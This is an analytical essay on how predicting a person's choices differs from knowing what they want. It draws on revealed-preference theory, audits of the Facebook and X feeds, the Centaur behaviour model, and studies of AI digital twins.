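# Predicting what a person will choose and knowing what that person wants

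## Three things a predictor of a person can be right about

A predictor of a person is any method that uses information about someone to make a claim about what that person will do, say or want. Insurers and pollsters have made such predictions for generations, mostly about groups. Software now makes them about individuals when it ranks the posts a person sees, suggests their next purchase or, as an AI agent, books and buys things for them. The people who build these systems usually say they aim to learn someone's preferences, but "preferences" can mean several things, and a system can be right about one and wrong about another.

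Kleinberg, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, illustrate the trouble by imagining a "smart pantry" that tracks what its owner eats and reorders food to match. Its maker gains nothing from selling more food, and its profit depends on owners liking the pantry enough to buy another or tell their friends. The pantry handles staples very well. The milk never runs out, and the pantry occasionally orders a sample of something the owner had never heard of and turns out to like. But the owner cannot leave an open bag of Doritos alone and, knowing this, has long allowed only a few small bags into the house. The pantry replaces the small bags with large ones, then orders more large ones. The owner ends up eating far more Doritos than they want to, and would hesitate to pay anything for the machine.

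The forecasts that the owner would eat the large bags were accurate throughout. The mistake was to infer that the owner wanted them, and more data of the same kind would not have corrected it, because a longer record would still show only what the owner ate. Kleinberg and colleagues call this an inversion problem, in which the builder cares about a person's state of mind but has to infer it from data on behaviour.

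A *choice forecast* is a prediction of which option a person will take in a given situation. A *self-report* is what a person says about their own attitudes, tastes, traits or reasons when asked. An *endorsed wish* is what a person would stand by after adequate information, time and reflection. Endorsed wishes are the hardest to pin down, because nobody keeps a record of them and philosophers disagree about how much reflection is adequate. Kleinberg and colleagues use "preferences" in a similar sense, to mean what people would choose if they chose more deliberately and consciously. They add that nobody can hope to measure true preferences, and they question what the term even means. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) defines a related notion, *reflective endorsement*, as the degree to which a person, looking back from a chosen time, still supports the course that things took, so the answer may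 change with the time chosen.

Suppose that Ruth owns the pantry and has also filled in the questionnaire that came with it.

| | What she will do | What she says she wants | What she would stand by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk | Drink it daily | Milk always in the house | Milk always in the house |
| Crisps | Finish a large bag in an evening | A few small bags | A few small bags |
| Weekday dinners | Heat up a tin of soup | Fresh ingredients, to cook from scratch | Soup, and the evening free |
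| Breakfast cereal | Eat the same brand every morning | That brand | Another brand, once she knew how much sugar hers contains |

With the crisps, temptation leads Ruth to act against both what she says she wants and what she would want on reflection. With the dinners, what she says is misleading. She likes to think of herself as someone who cooks, and says so on questionnaires, but if she thought it over she would decide that soup was the right choice for a tired evening. A forecast based on her shopping would serve her better for dinners than her own instructions. With the cereal, her behaviour and her answers agree, and a predictor could get both exactly right, but both rest on a false belief about sugar.

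Ruth is invented, but a study of Facebook found a similar gap between what people do and what they say they want. Kleinberg and colleagues describe this audit, which Agan and others published in 2022. Facebook's Feed ranks friends' posts by predicting whether the user will engage with them. The auditors found that, for white users in the United States, Feed ranked posts by Black friends systematically lower, and the reverse held for Black users. In India, it ranked posts by Muslim friends lower for Hindu users. The pattern remained when the auditors controlled for users' interest in what their friends had posted. Yet when asked how much they would like to see particular posts, users valued posts from both groups of friends about equally.

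The survey answers may have been merely polite, since people seldom admit to caring less about friends of another race, and a self-report is not the same as an endorsed wish. Two other findings make mere politeness less likely but don't rule it out. Facebook's tool for suggesting new friends, where users click much more deliberately, showed no such pattern. And in a laboratory version of a recommender system, time pressure seemed to increase the bias. Both findings fit the explanation Kleinberg and colleagues favour, that people show a bias in quick, automatic clicks that they drop when they slow down.

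People confuse the three mostly because they so often agree. Much of what anyone does in a day, such as buying milk, is something they would also say they wanted and would stand by if pressed. A test on Ruth's whole shopping list would therefore show her conduct and wishes agreeing on nearly every item, and an average would hide the few disagreements. Records of clicks and purchases also accumulate for free, while surveys cost money. Behaviour seems to need no interpreting, since a purchase looks as though it already shows what the buyer wanted. There is also a respectable theory behind treating the three as one.

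### Revealed preference

Economists once explained choices by saying that a person prefers X to Y because X gives more pleasure. Nobody could measure pleasure, and in the early twentieth century Vilfredo Pareto argued that economists should use rankings instead. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis" and defining preference by choice, with no reference to anything in the mind. This is called *revealed preference*.

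The central condition of revealed preference theory is the weak axiom. If a shopper buys a bundle of goods x at prices p when a different bundle y would have cost no more, so that p·x ≥ p·y, she has revealed a preference for x over y. The axiom requires that if she ever buys y at other prices q, x must cost more than y at those prices, so that q·x > q·y. It makes no reference to her feelings. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck 2024) traces how economists built on this condition. Houthakker strengthened it in 1950 until it had all the consequences for demand that the older theory of utility had, and in 1967 Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite list of choices. Economists now make choice forecasts by fitting such a function to the choices they have seen and using it to predict those they have not, and there is nothing wrong with doing so.

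Beck separates this method from the bolder claims that choices are the only evidence economists should consider and that a preference simply is a pattern in choices. The pantry's maker needs the second claim to say that the machine has learned what Ruth wants. It is unclear how many economists hold this view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they have largely not followed Samuelson that far, but Beck reports that the view still has considerable influence among them.

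The economist Amartya Sen argued against inferring people's preferences from their choices alone in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973). In *Rational Fools* (1977), he wrote that this approach presumes both too little and too much. It presumes too little because there are other sources of information about what people prefer, such as asking them. It presumes too much because a choice may be a compromise among several considerations, of which the chooser's own welfare is only one.

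Sen also argues in his 1977 essay that the theory gets its results by definition. If whatever a person chooses is called "preferred", and a numerical version of that ranking is called "utility", then anyone whose choices are consistent is maximising their own utility, whether they are an egoist, an altruist or a class-conscious militant. His main counterexample is commitment, which he distinguishes from sympathy. If knowing that others are being tortured makes you sick, your concern is sympathy, and stopping the torture improves your own life too. If it leaves you feeling no worse but you think it wrong and are ready to act, your concern is commitment, which separates what you choose from what is good for you. Ruth's crisps are a case of behaviour departing from welfare through weakness. With commitment it departs through principle, and a predictor that inferred welfare from choices would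 go wrong in both cases.

Sen argued that economists had used a single preference ordering to reflect a person's interests, represent their welfare, summarise their idea of what should be done, and describe what they actually do. Sen wrote that someone with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool". Sen also held that observing choices alone cannot settle how much commitment there is in people's behaviour, and that the evidence has to include introspection and discussion. This means relying partly on self-reports, which have their own failings.

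Philosophers have lately defended the view that Sen attacked, and Beck sets out two standard objections to it. The objection from belief uses Johanna Thoma's example of Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi thinking it is avocado cream. Anyone who infers that Sam likes eating wasabi by the spoonful will predict badly from then on. Ruth's cereal is a milder case of the same thing. The objection from causality is that economists cite preferences to explain choices, and a pattern of choosing cannot explain itself. The most careful version of the defence restricts the claim to economics. An economist who tells a waiter that she prefers red wine is talking about her state of mind, but when she writes "prefers" in a model she is using a technical term for a pattern of choice. Beck rejects even this version. The dispute hardly matters for knowing what somebody wants, because if "preference" is only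 a technical term for a pattern of choice, then a machine that has learned Ruth's preferences has learned to forecast her choices, and nothing follows about what she wants.

### What machine learning calls a preference

Machine-learning researchers also call a recorded choice a preference. To tune a language model, engineers show a person two candidate answers and record which one the person picks. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) gives the usual assumption that the picks come from a hidden reward r\*(x, y), a score for giving answer y to request x. Engineers fit a stand-in for this reward by maximum likelihood, adjusting it until the recorded picks are as probable as possible.

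The result depends on what they assume about how people pick. The research reported in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) had people compare short stretches of behaviour in a simulated grid world. One assumption was that people favour the stretch that collects more reward, the other that they favour the stretch that falls less far short of the best available play. The shortfall assumption predicted people's picks better, and the choice between the two affected how well the learned reward matched what people were after. So even here, where nobody is tempted by anything, the record of picks does not interpret itself. (How far choices leave goals open is a matter for proof, and the proof is discouraging.)

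In *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that such records mix a person's values with impulse purchases, social pressure, addiction and passing fads. Somebody who puts career before relationships looks the same in the data whether the cause is ambition or other people's expectations. The objection gains force from a thesis that *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) criticises, which holds that an AI system is aligned with a person if it acts to maximise the satisfaction of that person's preferences. This is at least a plausible ideal if "preferences" means endorsed wishes, but if it means recorded choices, the smart pantry counts as aligned.

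*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared two ways of telling an AI agent what one prefers. Its 267 American participants chose between the lotteries in thirteen pairs, wrote instructions for an agent that would make similar choices for them, and then made thirteen new choices. An agent given only the earlier choices matched 74% of the new ones, while an agent given only the written instructions matched 71%. Two past choices were enough for an agent to do as well as it did with the instructions. Ellis and Huang conclude that people communicate their preferences more effectively by choosing than by writing, which treats matching a person's later choices as the measure of knowing their preferences.

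The study, though, scored predictions from both the instructions and the choice data against later choices. Some participants switched between a safer and a riskier lottery when the odds of both shrank by the same factor, which standard theory says should make no difference. Their choices were harder to predict by either method, and hardest from their instructions. Ellis and Huang think the instructions describe people's preferences poorly, because instructions that an AI wrote after facing the same choices predicted about as well as the choice data did. But a participant might also have written down the rule they would stand by and then failed to follow it. Scoring against later choices can't distinguish that participant from one who described their preferences poorly.

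### Wanting to want

A recorded choice leaves out some of the structure of what a person wants. Sen suggested that people rank their own preference rankings, as when somebody says they wish they liked vegetarian food more. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) points out that this second ranking can also affect behaviour, so a diner may order the vegetarian dish while still liking the lamb better.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt had worked out a similar idea in a 1971 essay on free will. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a second-order desire is a desire to have a certain desire. A doctor who treats addicts might want to crave the drug, in order to understand the patients, without wanting the craving to lead to an injection. When someone does want a particular desire to move them to act, Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition, and he holds that having such volitions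 is essential to being a person.

Frankfurt describes three drug addicts. One hates the addiction, fights it and loses. Another, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has never cared which of their desires wins. The third is delighted to be addicted and would not have it otherwise. All three take the drug, so a forecast that they will take it would be correct for each. But the forecast doesn't show whether supplying the drug gives the person what they want, and the answer is different in each case.

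A second-order volition is still not the same as an endorsed wish. The Pomona College class notes on the essay include the questions of whether a person's second-order desires are always what they really want, and why one should stop at the second order. These are fair questions. Someone brought up to be ashamed of a harmless pleasure may sincerely want not to be moved by it, yet might drop that wish after an honest conversation. Frankfurt's account explains how a person can act on a desire while disowning it, but not which of the two attitudes would survive reflection.

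### When the prediction and the person disagree

Suppose an assistant with a long record of successful predictions tells Ruth that she is mistaken about what she wants. If it has been predicting what she says about herself, its record gives her little reason to believe it, because by that standard any departure from what she says now is an error. If it has been predicting her choices, it may well be right about what she will do. She already knew that about the crisps, which is why she asked for small bags, but with the dinners the same kind of record would have told her something true about herself that she had missed. Only accuracy about her endorsed wishes bears directly on the disagreement, and nobody has the correct answers needed to score those predictions. When an AI's picture of a person's wishes differs from what the person says, which kind of accuracy would give that person a reason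 to follow the AI, and how much of it would the AI need?

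## Forecasting choices: what the score rewards

### From a log to a ranking

People leave records of what they choose, so accuracy about choices is the easiest kind to get and to check. A company that wants to forecast choices starts with a log in which each line gives a situation, the options available and the option the person took. Engineers train a program on most of the log, adjusting it until its forecasts fit the choices, and then test it on the rest.

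The usual measure of error is the *negative log-likelihood*. If the program gave probability p to the option that the person took, the penalty for that line is −ln p. Having given that option 90% costs about 0.11, and having given it 10% costs about 2.3. Now suppose people take a certain option on a share q of the occasions that look alike in the log. A program that forecasts p on all of them pays an average penalty of

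−[q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)],

which is smallest when p = q. The best score therefore goes to the program that matches how often people do a thing, and nothing in the formula depends on why they do it.

Suppose Ruth, the owner of the smart pantry, also shops through an app that lists one brand of biscuits first. She is usually in a hurry and takes that brand on 30 visits out of 100. From a shuffled list, she would take it on 10. The best forecast is 30%, and it stays correct as long as the app keeps its order. But 30% overstates how much Ruth likes the biscuits, because some of those purchases came from their place on the screen. If the log doesn't record the order of the list, more data won't show how many. Engineers can record the order and correct for it, but Ruth's hurry is harder to record.

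Social media feeds work in the same way on a larger scale. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* reports that Twitter receives about 400 million new posts a day, of which an active user reads a few hundred. Software picks candidate posts for each user and ranks them by forecasting what the user will do with each. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) report in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* that Twitter's ranking in April 2023 relied on forecasts of ten kinds of engagement, including reposting, replying and lingering on a post for at least two minutes.

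The company then combines the forecasts using weights it sets. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, note that the site, now called X, has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. At that weighting, a post with a 5% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.05 + 27 × 0.01 = 0.32. A post with a 20% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance of a reply scores about 0.23. It ranks lower although the user is four times as likely to like it, and this can happen even when every forecast is exactly right.

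### Haste in the training data

In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) used a small model to show how a passing state of mind can affect a ranking. Let u be the value of a post to a user, let g be 1 if its author belongs to another social group and 0 if not, and let b be the strength of the user's snap bias against that group. The chance of a click is L(u(1 − bg)), where L is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The bias b is larger when people choose fast. Suppose two posts are each worth u = 2 to the user and b is 0.5. The chance of a click is 88% for the post from the user's own group and 73% for the other. A perfect forecaster of clicks would rank the first post higher, even though the user values both equally.

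Agan and colleagues use "value" to mean what people would prefer on slower consideration. Nobody can observe this directly, so they tested instead whether hurried choices produce more biased rankings. They asked 981 people to choose four films out of 42, each with a recommendation from a stranger. They assigned the strangers' names to the films at random, so a name could signal race and gender but had no connection to the film. In the rushed condition, people had five minutes on a clock that counted down in milliseconds. In the other condition, they had fifteen minutes and read that this was plenty.

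Unhurried participants were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender's name suggested someone from their own group, and rushed participants were 3.1 points more likely, against a base rate of 17.8%. The researchers then trained one ranking program on the rushed choices and another on the unhurried ones, and tested both on the same set of people, whose choices they had left out of the training. The program trained on rushed choices ranked own-group recommendations 2.7 places higher than the others, and the one trained on unhurried choices ranked them about one place higher.

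A second experiment, with 753 white men, gave a less clear result. The men showed no reliable favouritism in either condition, and their small tendency towards it did not grow under time pressure (0.5 points when rushed, 0.8 when not). Yet the programs trained on their choices still favoured own-group recommendations, by 3.3 and 1.9 places. Agan and colleagues explain that a program averages over all the people and films that share the same recorded features, which removes much of the noise that hides a slight tendency in the raw choices. Ranking then turns a slight difference in probability into a gap of several places. This is good evidence that a forecaster can bring out a bias too faint to detect in the people it learned from, but poor evidence that hurrying caused the bias. That claim rests mainly on the first experiment.

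### Centaur

Most forecasters cover one kind of choice, such as clicks or film picks. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) tried to build one that would forecast what people do in any psychology experiment that can be put into words. They rewrote the records of 160 experiments as plain text, giving the instructions and then each participant's session trial by trial. The records hold about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people, in tasks ranging from gambling on slot machines to memory tests. To make their model, Centaur, they took Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B and trained a small set of added parameters on this text. They counted errors only on the words that recorded participants' responses, so learning to write good instructions did not improve the model's score.

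The team kept back a tenth of the participants for testing. On these people, Centaur's average penalty was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for the tasks. Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64% to the response the person actually made, and the specialised models gave about 57%. Centaur did better than the specialised models in all but one experiment. It also did better on some tasks it had not been trained on, including a familiar learning task retold with magic carpets instead of spaceships (0.51 against 0.61) and a slot-machine task with three machines instead of two (0.42 against 0.98).

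These scores reward forecasting people's mistakes as much as their tastes. If a participant in a memory test misremembers a list, the correct forecast is their mistaken answer, even though they would withdraw it on seeing the list again. This is useful to psychologists who want to know how memory fails, but it would be a fault in a tool presented as acting on the person's behalf.

Critics have mostly asked what Centaur's accuracy rests on. Centaur forecasts a participant's next response using that participant's earlier ones. If someone has pressed the left button five times in a row, a forecaster that predicts "left" will probably be right, even without any information about what the buttons do. A harder test is to have Centaur play a whole session by itself, feeding its own responses back in. Binz and colleagues did this with three tasks, and on one of them Centaur averaged 54.1 points where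 people averaged 52.8. But *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) found a large gap between forecasting and playing on a task in which the better option changes partway through. It also reported that a specialised model did better than Centaur on a card-sorting test outside Centaur's training data.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, changed the instructions, for example to "Please choose option A", and concluded that Centaur has a basic limitation in understanding instructions. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* likewise argues that the model may be using a shortcut to forecast choices instead of basing its forecasts on the task. If so, its forecasts are least reliable when the person's goal has changed but the record looks the same as before, a situation that an assistant acting for people would often meet.

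Other critics accept Centaur's forecasts but reject the description of it as a model of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, and adds that the same method would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, whether or not it came from humans. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) argues that Centaur does the same thing in every experiment, continuing a story about somebody taking part. It adds that one can admire how well Centaur does this without believing that it thinks as the participant does.

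Binz and colleagues used Centaur to help find out how people were choosing. In one experiment, participants picked between two products using ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. The researchers prompted another language model to describe what people were doing, and it produced a rule in which people count the positive ratings and use the best expert to break ties. Written as a formula, this rule fitted the choices better than the strategies that the original experimenters had considered, but still far worse than Centaur (181.7 against 72.5, where lower is better). The team then looked at the choices that Centaur forecast well and the rule missed. In all of them, people had gone against the majority of experts to follow a more reliable one. A formula that combined the number of positive ratings with the experts' reliability scored 71.7, as good as Centaur, and is easy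 to interpret.

Here the forecaster measured how much was left to explain, and further work supplied the explanation. The formula describes what moves people when they choose, but it doesn't show whether they know this about themselves or would be content to keep choosing that way.

### Knowing what moved you

In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) tested the first of these to learn when a program should offer to draft an email. Fifty people who handle email at work played a project manager at a large technology company and read pairs of short invented scenarios. For each pair, they chose which email they would rather have an AI draft. The sixteen scenarios covered every combination of four features: urgent or not, laborious or easy to write, from an important or less important sender, and routine or novel. Each person judged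 fifteen pairs, for a total of 750 choices.

The researchers used these choices to estimate a strength π for each scenario, with a standard model in which scenario i beats scenario j with probability πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ). They then calculated the rank correlation between strength and each of four features, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none. The correlation was 0.597 for effort, 0.244 for both the sender's importance and how routine the email was, and about zero for urgency. The 0.244 correlations were too weak to distinguish from chance. In a survey at the end, the same participants on average ranked urgency as the most important of the four features.

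To see what a designer loses by this, Lai and colleagues compared rules that forecast people's choices using different weights for the four features.

| Rule | Urgency | Effort | Sender | Routine or novel | Choices forecast correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights from behaviour | 0% | 55% | 22.5% | 22.5% | 61.3% |
| Equal weights | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 58.9% |
| Weights from people's rankings | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 57.7% |
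| Always guess the commoner answer | – | – | – | – | 55.2% |

The gap between the rule from behaviour and the rule from people's rankings is 3.6 points, or 27 choices out of 750. The researchers scored the behavioural rule on the same choices they used to set its weights, which slightly inflates its score, but a machine-learning model tested on new choices reached 60.5%. So the gap is real but small, and the accuracy of every method here is much closer to chance than to 100%.

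The study gives fair evidence that people don't reliably report why they choose. Participants mentioned urgency in 20.3% of the explanations they gave on the spot for each choice, but 66% of participants mentioned it when they looked back at the end. Lai and colleagues suggest that urgent emails are stressful and so come easily to mind, and that wanting help with a deadline sounds more professional than wanting to avoid hard work.

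But the paper's title implies more than this. Nobody in the study predicted their own preferences. To test that, the researchers would have had to ask people which email they would pick before they picked it. They asked for reasons instead, and someone can know which of two songs they prefer but be bad at explaining why. The researchers also asked what makes an email worth drafting, whereas in the task people chose which email they wanted an AI to draft. A reply to an urgent message from a director may be the email most worth writing, but a person might still prefer to write it alone.

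The disagreement may also be smaller than it appears. Lai and colleagues describe a complete inversion between what people say and what they do, but people's average rankings of urgency (2.06) and effort (2.18) were nearly tied. The rule built on those rankings gave them weights of 40% and 30%, so part of its poor score may come from the conversion. People's on-the-spot explanations were also better than the headline figure suggests. Some said the email was complex (14.7%) and others said it was too simple to need help (12.8%). Both reasons concern effort, and together they make up about a quarter of all explanations, more than those about urgency.

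Finally, the study uses "behaviour" to mean answers about imaginary emails that nobody had to write, which are closer to self-reports than to records of conduct. It compares what people said about particular cases with what they said in general terms, and finds that the general statements predict the particular answers poorly. That matters for anyone designing a settings page. But the finding doesn't settle which of the two a person would stand by, since no one showed the participants their own pattern of answers and asked whether they were happy with it.

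### What people click on and what they ask for

Feeds allow a comparison with real behavior, and the Facebook audit by Agan and colleagues is the most detailed example. They interviewed 662 Facebook users in the United States by video while the users shared their screens. An interviewer noted the first 60 items in each person's Feed and the apparent race of the friends who had posted, and the user rated each friend's post from 1 ("can skip") to 7 ("definitely want to see"). The interviewers also went through the first 60 suggestions in People You May Know, Facebook's tool for finding new friends, with 436 of the users.

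Among posts that users said they equally wanted to see, Feed placed those by friends of the user's own race 1.19 places higher (standard error 0.208). In India, where the researchers interviewed 200 people and compared Hindus with Muslims, the own-group advantage was 1.11 places (standard error 0.398). The bias is a little over one place in sixty, but stated interest affected ranking so little that, in the American data, an own-group post from the bottom quarter of a user's ratings ranked higher on average than an out-group post from the next quarter up.

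The friend suggestions showed no detectable bias. The American data rule out an advantage of more than about a fifth of a place, but the Indian sample is too small to rule out one of 0.8 of a place. Agan and colleagues attribute the difference between the two tools to deliberation. Respondents to a separate survey of 300 people reported thinking harder about whom to befriend than about which posts to engage with. The researchers also take the difference as evidence that the ratings of friends' posts were not merely polite, since politeness should have distorted the ratings for both tools.

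That argument is weaker than it looks, because the two ratings measured different things. For friend suggestions, users rated how familiar the person was, and hardly anyone is tempted to be polite about that. Better evidence against politeness is that when the researchers asked 50 participants what they thought the study was about, none mentioned race. To hide a preference, a user would also have had to keep a running count of their ratings for each group across sixty posts.

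For 104 of the users, the interviewers also recorded the last ten posts each person had reacted to or commented on. Friends from the user's own group had written 44.7% of the posts that users rated highest, 50.5% of the first ten posts in their feeds, and 59.9% of the ten they had engaged with. On this measure, users' engagement was further from their ratings than Facebook's ranking was. A forecaster trained to match that engagement more closely would have moved the feed further from the ratings.

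Milli and colleagues ran a similar comparison on Twitter in February 2023. They used a browser extension to collect the top ten posts from the personalised feeds of 806 participants, and they also collected the ten latest posts from accounts each person followed. The second list reflects users' own choices of whom to follow, so any difference between the two comes from the ranking. Participants then saw all the posts in random order and said, among other things, whether they wanted to see posts like each one.

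Milli and colleagues report effects in standard deviations, which allow comparison across questions; 0.2 is usually thought small and 0.5 moderate. Twitter's ranking favoured posts that expressed anger (0.47) and hostility to the other political side (0.24), and people felt worse about the other side after reading the ranked posts (−0.17). Overall, users wanted the ranked posts very slightly more than the latest ones (0.06), but for political posts they wanted the ranked ones less (−0.18). Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranking makes people spend more time on the site, though people can spend longer on something and get less out of it.

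The overall figure of 0.06 matters as much as the political one. On the whole, engagement forecasts were a slightly better guide to what people said they wanted than the time of posting was. The problem was concentrated in political posts, as Ruth's was in a few items on her shopping list.

The gap also depends on which behaviour a company forecasts. Epstein and colleagues collected the feeds of 715 American users of X in autumn 2024, labelled each post with the values it expressed, such as tradition or caring for others, and compared these with the values the users considered important. Posts from accounts that people followed matched their values fairly well, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. The values that the ranking promoted had a slight negative correlation with users' own values (−0.15). This correlation was more negative for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04),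 and in a repeat of the study it was slightly positive for Republicans.

Likes and reposts correlated with users' values (0.22 to 0.41), but replies hardly did (0.06 for Republicans and −0.07 for Democrats). Epstein and colleagues suspect that people reply to posts to argue with them, and that the ranking, which weights replies heavily, then shows them more such posts. The data on individual engagement are thin (961 actions by 149 people), and the researchers say the causal explanation still needs a proper test.

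### The case for trusting behaviour

All this treats what people say as the standard, and there is a respectable case against that. Milli and colleagues note that economists usually give priority to choices, because answers may fail to predict what people do and may reflect what they think the researcher hopes to hear. Answering a question is free, whereas buying something means giving up money. Behaviour can also correct what people say. Ruth's tins of soup are a better guide to her weekday dinners than her questionnaire. In Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, an AI agent learned as much from a couple of a participant's past choices as from their written instructions. And if Lai and colleagues are right about why people name urgency, people were more candid in their choices than in the survey.

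The same suspicion applies to people's accounts of their own news reading. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) interviewed twenty Americans aged 18 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but engaged with posts from unreliable sources. The participants blamed this gap on algorithms that favour engagement over quality. An economist might answer that nearly everyone claims to want accurate news, and that blaming the feed for one's own tastes is convenient. The study can't show how common the gap is, because the researchers excluded the four people who didn't have one.

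Ranking by what people say also has drawbacks. Milli and colleagues built a new list from the ten posts each person most wanted, out of the roughly twenty they had rated. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's ranking, but nearly all of the improvement came from removing posts by the other political side and hostility aimed at the reader's own side. Hostility aimed at the other side barely changed. In the Facebook audit, by contrast, asking people had reduced bias towards their own racial or religious group. Milli and colleagues think political loyalty, unlike that bias, may be partly deliberate, so slowing down does not remove it. They had only about twenty posts per person, half of them picked by Twitter's ranking, and a larger pool might have included civil posts from the other side that people would have been glad to see.

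The argument that behaviour is hard to fake is strongest when a choice is slow and requires sacrifice. Someone who moves house has shown a good deal about where they want to live. Someone who lingers on a post for two minutes has given up little and may not have decided anything. They weren't trying to impress anyone, but their lingering may still not show what they want.

Agan and colleagues propose using both survey answers and clicks. A platform could ask a small sample of users how much they want to see particular posts, find the kinds of post for which their answers and clicks differ, and correct everyone's ranking accordingly. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop at which experts from seven large platforms agreed that many platforms already forecast users' survey answers as well as their clicks, and that ranking partly by the forecast answers can make users more likely to return. Researchers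 also forecast both self-reports and choices when they build digital twins, which are language models that answer questions as a particular person would.

Under the second proposal, a platform would ask users how much thought they give to actions such as hovering over a post or writing a comment, rather than which posts they want to see. It would then compare a quick action with a slower one and treat the difference as a sign of bias. This assumes that people's actions better reflect what they want when they think longer. The assumption is reasonable for snap judgments about a stranger's name, but it looks doubtful for replies on X. Writing a reply takes more thought than tapping "like", yet the likes were closer to what users said they valued.

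## Reproducing what people say about themselves

A *digital twin* is a language model that answers as a particular person would. It learns mostly from what that person has said, whereas programs that forecast clicks and purchases learn from what people do. Market researchers already buy access to twins, which are quicker and cheaper to survey than people.

### How researchers build a twin

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built AI twins of 1,052 American adults. They revised the study in November 2026, using Claude Opus 5.5 as the underlying model. Three of them have founded Simile, a company that develops such simulations, but they designed the study and ran its first analyses before that.

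An AI interviewer talked with each participant by voice for about two hours. It followed a fixed script, which included a request for the participant's life story, and made up follow-up questions as it went. The transcripts averaged about 6,500 words. Participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances, and a 44-item questionnaire on the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). They also played five economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

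The researchers did no training to make the main twins. They put a participant's transcript, survey answers or both into the model's prompt, told it to imitate that person, and asked up to four questions at a time. They removed the answers they wanted the model to predict and, for a personality item, every answer about the same trait. They also dropped 27 survey questions that were too similar to something in the interview script.

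Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, used survey answers instead of an interview. They asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions over three rounds, covering personality, reasoning, attitudes to money and other topics. Each twin's prompt lists the person's questions, answer options and answers, except for 88 questions that the researchers held back for testing and repeated in a fourth round.

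Both studies test predictions against another answer by the same person. If Ruth ticks "strongly agree" and her twin does too, the twin is scored as correct, whether or not the statement is true of Ruth.

### Attitudes, personality and money

The table gives the main results from Park and colleagues. Higher numbers are better for the survey. The numbers for personality and the games are average errors, so lower is better.

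| | Same answer for everyone | Twin from demographics | Twin from interview and surveys | The person, two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey, answers matched | 59.3% | 60.4% | 72.8% | 79.5% |
| Big Five, error on a scale of 1 to 5 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Economic games, error on a scale of 0 to 1 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

Knowing a person's age, race, politics and similar details barely improved the model's predictions over giving everyone the most common answer. The interview and surveys closed two-thirds of the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency on the General Social Survey, half of it on personality, and none of it on the games.

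According to *Identity from the Outside* (2026), the often-quoted 85% for these twins is their score divided by the score people got when repeating their own answers, not the share of answers the twins got right. It comes from an earlier version of the study. The same division gives the newest twins 92%, but it also gives 75% to a program that predicts the most common answer for everyone.

A digital twin could match a person's answers more often than that person does, so people's own consistency is not a strict upper limit on accuracy. Suppose Ruth wavers on a yes-or-no question and says yes 80% of the time. If she is asked twice, her answers will agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a twin that always predicts yes will be right 80% of the time.

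The games are the only part of the table in which people gave up money. In the dictator game, for example, one player decides how to split a sum with another player who has no say. The twins' choices were closer to the highest-earning option than people's were, and richer data did not change this. One explanation is that the model is too strongly geared towards maximizing earnings to imitate ordinary players.

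That can't be the whole explanation. Park and colleagues also trained a smaller model on other participants' choices in the same games, and it went from being too calculating to being too generous. Its error was 0.24 when it had people's two-hour interviews and their surveys, and 0.25 when it had only their demographics. It reached both figures by giving nearly everyone the same answer, so the interviews barely helped it tell players apart.

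Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture how people understand themselves and the values they express, but not how these turn into behaviour when money or reputation is at stake. This fits the pattern in the table. Interviews and personality questionnaires both ask people to describe themselves, so the model is predicting one self-description from another. Someone who sincerely describes themselves as generous can still keep most of the money when asked to share it.

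But five games are a small sample, and the interview may have contained little about how people treat strangers. The researchers propose adding records of what people do, such as their everyday computer use. If those records closed the gap, the cause would be the reliance on self-reports.

### Accuracy and correlation

Toubia and colleagues tested their twins mostly on well-known psychological experiments, which may have appeared in a language model's training data. Many of the same researchers then ran a harder test, reported in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science Advances* in 2026). They invited the participants back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a certain article or apply for a certain job. In total, 1,784 people took part, and their twins answered the same questions.

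Peng and colleagues use two measures. *Accuracy* is about distance. If a person answers h and the twin answers t, the accuracy for that answer is

1 − |h − t| / (length of the scale).

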